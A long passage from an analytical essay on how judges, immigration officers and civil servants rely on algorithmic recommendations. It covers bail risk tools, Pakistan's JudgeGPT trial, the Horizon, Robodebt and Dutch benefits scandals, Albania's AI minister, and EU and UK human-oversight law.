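The assessment made almost no difference overall, though tentative evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for high-risk men. The trial's samples were small enough that it could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. Such a difference would be only slightly smaller than the effect of the recommendation near Kentucky's cut-off, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The judge may also have learned the assessment's logic from the even-numbered cases and applied it to the odd-numbered ones, which would have hidden part of the assessment's effect.

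*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that later analyses of the trial found that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Judges made nearly the same decisions without the assessment, so most of this agreement probably does not reflect deference.

The review also describes work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they would. The departures associated with race led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The tool's influence declined over the years, although it should have grown if judges were becoming complacent.

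In interviews described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pennsylvania judges most often said they ignored a sentencing tool because it was not particularly helpful. Activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove the tool's most controversial features, including showing judges the risk scores. The judges' indifference to the remaining features is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated a confident prediction.

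Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign of over-reliance. The evidence on effects is less settled. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found what they call small reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. In a court that jails half its defendants, that ratio would lower the share jailed to about 39%, which is a big change. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the null result from Wisconsin deserves more weight than one might otherwise give a result from a single county.

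The conclusion about over-reliance is reasonable for judges who use risk scores, but it is based on averages. If one judge follows every recommendation and another does the opposite, the average effect could be zero.

### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. According to *The Human Factor*, the agency has used a risk assessment tool since 2012 to make these decisions more objective, efficient and accurate. Officers and their supervisors can accept or override its recommendation. The tool could originally recommend detention, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or leaving the decision to a supervisor, according to a court filing from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). ICE removed the bond option around February 2015.

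In 2017 the agency removed the option to release as well. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used this sudden change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before, although the tool could no longer recommend release for anyone. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

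This looks much more like deference than anything in the bail courts, but the tool was not the only influence on officers. President Trump had taken office that January promising tougher enforcement. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) presents evidence that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February, four months before ICE changed it. ICE may therefore have changed the tool to match a policy its officers had already started to apply. Albright adds that ICE changed the tool's predictions and recommendations at the same time, which makes it impossible to separate their effects.

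Override rates at ICE are hard to interpret for the same reason. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* gives official figures showing that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after changes to the algorithm in 2014. The rate may have fallen because officers became more deferential or because ICE moved the tool closer to what officers were already deciding.

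Perceived objectivity could still have mattered at the agency level. ICE adopted the tool to make its decisions more objective. After 2017, the tool did not recommend release at any level of risk, but ICE could still cite a "risk assessment." An outsider who trusted that label would have had little reason to suspect that a policy had replaced the assessment.

### A chatbot for Pakistan's judges

Risk scores address one narrow question, whereas a chatbot can research the law and draft the judgment. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (March 2026) reported that three in five US federal judges said they had used at least one generative AI tool for their work. The best evidence on how these tools affect judges' work comes from Pakistan.

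*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a test of a chatbot called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches more than 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for relevant passages and cites them in footnotes. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. Training in JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments, including practice in checking for invented citations.

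| Group | Judges | Additional logins per judge | Additional prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with training in its use | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with a general technology course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General technology course only | 182 | No access | No access |

Judges in both groups with access to JudgeGPT became more supportive of using AI in their work, but those trained to use it sent more than eight times as many prompts as the other group. Judges evidently needed to know how to use the tool, as well as have a favourable opinion of AI, before they would rely on it.

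Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where 20% of judges had received early access and training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The researchers had to compare whole districts because official records do not give figures for each judge, and they had only one year of data after the training. The estimate also seems high, and some of the increase may have had other causes. If the trained judges accounted for the whole gain, each would have resolved almost a third more cases while sending the chatbot about five prompts a week.

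The quality of the judges' work did not obviously decline. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% of the time for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Even so, a GPT model might give higher ratings to writing that another GPT model helped produce.

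The chat logs are the closest measure of over-reliance. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over a substantive part of judging by asking the chatbot what the right decision was, or having it supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance.

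According to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. But the total amount almost certainly rose. A fifth of the prompts in the logs delegated substantive judging, and trained judges sent nearly all of those logged prompts. At that rate, about 42 of each trained judge's 212 prompts would have delegated substantive judging, while judges who took only the general course sent about 25 prompts each for all purposes.

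These requests can be harmless, since a judge could ask for a proposed decision, check it against the file and reject it. But unlike the trials with doctors, this experiment leaves open whether judges noticed the chatbot's mistakes. Its main outcomes don't include how often judges accepted a wrong answer or opened the footnotes to check a source. Appeals are a slow and indirect substitute for these measures, since a higher court may take years to reverse a bad decision.

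### When officials go along with a recommendation

Elections test the role of blame more directly than Kentucky's law does. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. This suggests that judges were avoiding blame, because a visible mistake is more damaging just before a vote, while their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to improve for an election and then worsen again. The extra deference made little difference to misconduct rates.

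A recommendation to detain protects a judge from blame more than a recommendation to release does. A judge who detains someone as recommended runs little risk of blame. If the judge releases the person instead and they commit a serious crime, the file shows that the judge was warned. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics could point out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. When a judge follows a recommendation to release and the defendant commits a crime, the public can still see the crime and the name of the judge who released them.

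On this reasoning, officials should follow harsh recommendations more often than lenient ones. ICE officers did, and Kentucky's judges rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations they received. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected detention recommendations far more often than release recommendations. The law directed them to release most people, and they released 83% of defendants. ICE, by contrast, was already releasing only about one person in ten before it changed its tool. So what officials would have done without a recommendation seems to matter at least as much as whether the recommendation is harsh or lenient, though concern about blame may decide the cases in which they were unsure.

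Independence probably matters too. Hausman notes that ICE officers make decisions with stakes similar to those of bail judges but lack the judges' prestige and independence. A supervisor may reverse an officer's decision to depart from the tool, while a bail judge in Kentucky only had to tell a court employee the reason. No researcher has compared officials with different degrees of independence using the same tool on the same cases, and immigration enforcement differs from bail in many other ways. If independence does explain much of the difference, judges are a poor guide to how other officials will behave, because most people who process claims or investigate fraud for a government work under supervisors.

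## Government decisions made by computer and wrongly trusted

Court records seldom show what a judge thought of an algorithm. Official inquiries can reveal more about how people viewed a system, because they can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Judges, a royal commission and a parliamentary committee have examined government computer systems at the British Post Office, the Australian welfare department and the Dutch tax authority. The three systems led officials to demand money from thousands of people who did not owe it. The British system was accounting software, the Australian one did simple arithmetic, and the Dutch one included a basic statistical model that learned from past cases, so none was AI in the modern sense.

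Like accident reports, such inquiries follow failures, so they can't show how often trust in a computer is justified, but they do record what institutions did when someone told them the computer was wrong.

### Horizon

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local branches for the Post Office, which the British government owns. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon used a branch's transactions to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

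In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused branch accounts to show shortfalls that did not exist. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

The rise in convictions could have been a warning. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. That is a rise from about 8 a year to about 56. Either Horizon was detecting thefts that the old accounts had missed, or it was reporting shortfalls that did not exist.

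Even if Horizon had been very reliable, most of the large shortfalls it reported could have been false. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of every 2,000. It is right 99.95% of the time but still produces 72 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by subpostmasters cause another eight large shortfalls a year, nine out of ten are false. (The error rate is invented, and real branches also lose money through honest mistakes.) A prosecutor who knew only that Horizon was nearly always right would have had no good reason to think a particular subpostmaster was a thief.

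Evidence against Horizon built up slowly. Fujitsu's engineers logged bugs from the early years, while helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. *Computer Weekly* published the subpostmasters' stories in 2009, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. The next year a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster who had challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial, and the judge sent her to prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would stop other defendants joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

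In July 2013 Second Sight, the forensic accountants the Post Office had hired to investigate, reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. The same month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs and had not told the courts. Defence lawyers for people already convicted did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

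Belief in the computer can explain much of what investigators, juries and even some subpostmasters did, since many of the accused assumed they must have made a mistake. It is a poor explanation for the conduct of senior Post Office employees. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that some of them knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. Fraser compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to insisting that the earth is flat. The Post Office had losses to recover and a reputation to protect, and each conviction made it more damaging to admit that the system could be wrong.

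### A legal rule that the computer is right

English law made the Post Office's position easier to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed computer-produced statements as evidence only if the party relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statements. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

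A defendant who produces evidence of a possible fault shifts the burden back to the prosecution. But in the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Subpostmasters needed those logs to cast doubt on Horizon, yet they couldn't persuade anybody that the logs mattered until they had done so. Jo Hamilton, whose wrongful conviction the Court of Appeal quashed, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. The magazine reports that the Post Office supported the change in the law.

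The presumption has a practical purpose that has little to do with faith in machines. Prosecutors use computer evidence in huge numbers of driving cases, and calling an expert to vouch for the software in each would be slow and costly. But the rule leads courts to ask the wrong question. Nine experts told the government in November 2020 that it treats a computer as either working or not, when all computers have a latent tendency to fail, according to the Law Society Gazette. Horizon processed most transactions correctly but produced false shortfalls in unusual conditions, so a witness could have truthfully said that it was working on the day in question.

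Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views between January and April 2025. It suggested that new rules should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also wanted to leave out breathalyser readouts, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates its reading rather than merely recording it.

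In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew that amendment and proposed a milder one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.

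Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, accepted that this might be the right route but warned that it "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. He also cited examples the minister had sent him from Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols before a court relies on their output, and France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

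Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments, and the bill became law that spring as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions" for admitting computer evidence, a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption. The committee signed a set of rule amendments in June. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records that members agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same limit presumably applies to it. It therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026, with at most a better procedure for challenging it.

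The Post Office is still in dispute over Capture, a program that came on floppy disks and that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who first exposed Capture's faults, told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, according to Westminster Brief. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

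### Robodebt

Horizon's errors came from bugs. Australia's Robodebt scheme did exactly what its designers intended, and the result was unlawful.

Unemployed people and students in Australia reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took tax office figures for a person's yearly income, divided the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system calculated a debt, and the person had to prove it wrong.

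Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. The system averages her income over the year's 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, she appears to owe $450 for each of those fortnights, or $5,850 in all. She owes nothing, but she may need payslips from several years ago to prove it.

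Staff used to investigate such mismatches before raising a debt, and could ask an employer for records. The new scheme removed most of that work. A Senate committee reported in 2017 that the department had gone from sending about 20,000 notices a year to sending 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out the need for new legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a higher court, but the department did not appeal and kept sending notices. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with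 the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about his reasoning.

The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

There is little evidence here of faith in machines. The formula was simple enough to check by hand, and some officials had legal advice that it was wrong. The Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", gave far more weight to the savings that ministers and departments had promised in the budget, a political climate hostile to people on benefits, and officials who avoided asking for advice they did not want to receive.

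The computer mattered mainly because it let the department make accusations with little effort. An officer who had to investigate each case would soon have met people with irregular work and seen the flaw. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, much as the English presumption does, although no Australian court had told the department that its computer was always right.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

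In the Netherlands, people did most of the damage, and accounts that blame an algorithm for the whole scandal are misleading.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after television reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The tax authority began using a model to score each application for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used Dutch citizenship as one of its risk indicators, and that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewing officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

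An official in that position knows that the computer flagged the file as suspicious, but she has to guess why. She may therefore search the file until she finds a mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Nearly any file contains such a mistake, but nobody looks for them in files with low scores.

A small mistake could be ruinous because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to return all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

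Officials also accused whole groups without using a model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they could stop payments to all the parents who used it, assuming that about 80% of them were at fault. This human rule of thumb put innocent parents in much the same position as a bad algorithm would have.

The authority had good evidence against its approach by 2017. In March of that year one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had treated parents at one agency wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman criticised its handling of the same case that August. Managers set Palmen's memo aside, and Parliament did not see it until 2020.

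A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, Parliament for passing such a harsh law, and the courts for upholding it. The cabinet resigned the following month. According to the committee, the main pressures were political demands to stop fraud and a requirement that anti-fraud work pay for itself through the money it recovered. The judges and politicians who failed to question the results were trusting the tax authority, and few of them are likely to have had an opinion about its risk model.

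### What carries over to modern AI

In all three cases, the person accused had to disprove the result, often without easy access to the necessary information. Subpostmasters could not see Horizon's error logs, and people with Robodebt notices had to find payslips from years before. Modern AI could make this worse, because even the developer of a large neural network may be unable to explain one output, whereas an expert with access to Horizon's code and logs could eventually trace a false shortfall to a particular bug. In the March debate, a peer asked how someone harmed by a "glitch or misinformation" could make their case without proper access to the system. Levitt's procedural rules will have to provide a way to do this, which will also cost money. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that training judges and obtaining technical expertise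 can be expensive.

The English presumption also fits AI badly for a reason that did not arise with Horizon. A wrong calculation is a malfunction, but a language model can invent a court case without malfunctioning, because its function is to produce plausible text. A court that knew such a system was "operating properly" would still know almost nothing about whether its output was true.

Other features of the scandals may not apply to decisions made by AI. Robodebt applied one crude averaging formula to everyone, and a capable AI with access to payslips might have detected that the formula was wrong for casual workers. But better technology would not have stopped officials from keeping legal advice from Cabinet.

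### Mathwashing

Critics use the term *mathwashing* for using a calculation to make a contested choice look neutral. Fred Benenson, a former head of data at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, popularised the term in 2016. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police, uses *technowashing* for much the same thing. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy point out in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that critics apply these terms both to officials who want more objective criteria and to officials who want to avoid responsibility for a difficult decision.

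Some officials sincerely trust a formula and others use it as cover, and the remedies differ. Seeing how the formula treats casual workers might change the mind of an official who thinks it is neutral, but an official using it as cover already knows. The Post Office's statements about Horizon fit the second description for at least some senior staff. Robodebt does too, because a debt notice based on tax office data looked like a finding of fact when it rested on an assumption that government lawyers had already questioned. The Dutch risk score is harder to classify, since officials may well have thought that a model would select cases more fairly than they could.

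Mathwashing does not seem to protect officials once everybody knows a decision was wrong. Ozer and colleagues asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, by about 9% of the blame scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. In another sample, the algorithm's advice made no significant difference to blame. Officials may still use algorithms to share the blame, as Albright suspects Kentucky's judges did, but they could be wrong about how much this protects them.

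However, everyone in that experiment knew about the death. Horizon's reputation protected the Post Office at an earlier stage, because it led people to believe that no mistake had happened. An experiment closer to the scandals would show participants a disputed decision, tell half of them that a computer had made it, and ask them all whether it needed investigating.

### Albania's AI minister

Public bodies adopted Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch model to do accounts, save money or find fraud. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a reason much closer to the belief that machines are objective. He presented an AI system called Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would make government tenders "100% free of corruption". Corruption in public contracts has been a persistent problem in Albania and an obstacle to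 its joining the European Union, and an AI system has no relatives who could profit from a contract.

Diella had launched that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society had developed it with Microsoft. Unlike the older systems, it used a modern language model.

Diella's legal powers were much smaller than its title suggested. Albania's constitution assumes that ministers are people, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella could not hold office in its own right or answer to Parliament for a decision. Rama said Diella would take over decisions on tenders step by step, but Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation of the system.

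The public argument for appointing Diella was that a machine would be impartial. It is less clear that belief in this impartiality caused the appointment, which also brought Rama worldwide publicity and let him show the EU that he was doing something about corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested in Parliament when the government played a video speech by Diella's avatar. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each Socialist member of Parliament, which suggests that publicity was at least part of the reason for the appointment.

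The argument also leaves out the people who write the tender criteria, choose what data the system gets and decide when to change its instructions, any of whom could favour a friend's company. In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of the National Agency for Information Society and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders.

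## Human oversight required by law and tests of whether it works

Albania's government announced Diella without explaining how people would oversee it. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join, has written human oversight into its law on AI. That law relies on people being able to check the machines they are assigned to oversee, and researchers have tested whether civil servants, recruiters, bank staff and teachers can do so.

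### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, scoring credit and assessing claims for public benefits. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. The developer must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

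The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But police and border authorities may skip this step where the law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match could lead them to arrest someone.

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce a duty to keep people aware of one. To decide whether automation bias led an overseer to a wrong decision, a court needs to know what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there may be no settled answer. For example, a developer may define fair recruitment by a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. The paper also argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so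 deals poorly with causes of automation bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A developer can include a warning about the bias in the manual but has no control over how many files an overseer must review in a day.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date for the uses listed above is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products.

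The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI; now they only have to take measures to support employees' learning. The stated reason is that the stricter duty burdened small firms. That burden is real, but explaining automation bias to students was one of the few things that reduced commission errors in Skitka's cockpit experiments.

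### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

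The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with 2018 guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains why a reviewer might approve everything anyway. Computer recommendations can have "an air of rationality or infallibility", and reviewers may also lack time or skill, or want to reduce their own responsibility.

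In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole when it ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

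The ruling turns on who makes the decision in practice, which is the right test of whether it has been handed over. But it doesn't specify how much reliance counts as "strongly", and a bank's agreement with a score doesn't show how much the bank relied on it. Judges in Wisconsin usually agreed with their risk assessment but would have made nearly the same decisions without it. To prove reliance, a claimant would need to know what the bank's staff would have decided without seeing the score.

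Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which should make token human approval harder to defend.

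The main practical change is that a human may now look at a case only after the person affected has objected, and many people won't object. Robodebt showed how much harm this can do when the person also has to find the evidence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was talking mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, so his call doesn't contradict the 2025 Act, though the two are in some tension.

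### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they offer little protection, citing evidence that people struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. The policies also make a risky system easier to adopt, he argues, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. If the system then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

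The researcher Johannes Walter described the same false comfort to IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that too many people think they needn't worry about AI once a human looks over it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples, in a 2019 article, include the Air France crash of 2009.

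A more recent case fits fairly well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez did have some control, since she could have been watching the road instead of her phone. But accident investigators also blamed Uber, which had done little to counter the likely loss of attention in someone who watches a car drive itself for hours.

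Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

Defenders of oversight reply that most of its failures happened under poor conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay alert, and the right intentions. The reviewing officials in the Dutch benefits scandal lacked access to the relevant facts, because nobody told them why the model had flagged a file. Their failure is little evidence of what a well-informed reviewer could do. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that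 overseers learn from colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, so an office that isolates them will make them worse at the job.

Green would accept human oversight if there were evidence that it worked, so his disagreement with the AI Act is over what to do without that evidence. The Act allows a high-risk system onto the market if its developer has designed it for effective oversight, whereas Green would keep a public agency from using it until somebody had shown that the oversight worked. His position seems stronger for systems that can take away a person's liberty or income. It would be harder to justify where the current human process is slow or prejudiced and the delay would also harm people.

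Good oversight may also cancel out the savings that made AI attractive. Universities in a British trial of AI marking found that keeping academics in charge was complicated and might save no time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026). Overseers may also be hard to motivate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that they need to find the work meaningful, but an expert who used to do a task may not enjoy watching a computer do it.

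### Deference that depends on whom the advice concerns

An overseer may follow a machine's advice mainly when it confirms a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence* and tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

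In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. However, its participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants neither deferred to the algorithm more than to the expert nor favoured advice that fitted the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then fresh in the news, had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible but untested, and if it is right, the alertness may fade.

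Selective adherence would be hard to detect from override rates. An office whose staff reject a fifth of recommendations would look vigilant even if every rejection benefited the same kind of applicant.

The European Commission's research centre ran a larger test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

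About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Always following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

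The grades still changed whom professionals chose. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Each recommendation had only a weak influence, but they all shifted decisions in the same direction across more than 5,700 choices.

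The payment complicates the result because the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one (about 91% against 85%, by the researchers' figures), so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. Real recruiters face similar pressure. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge the company's guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

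### Effort, attitudes and the word "AI"

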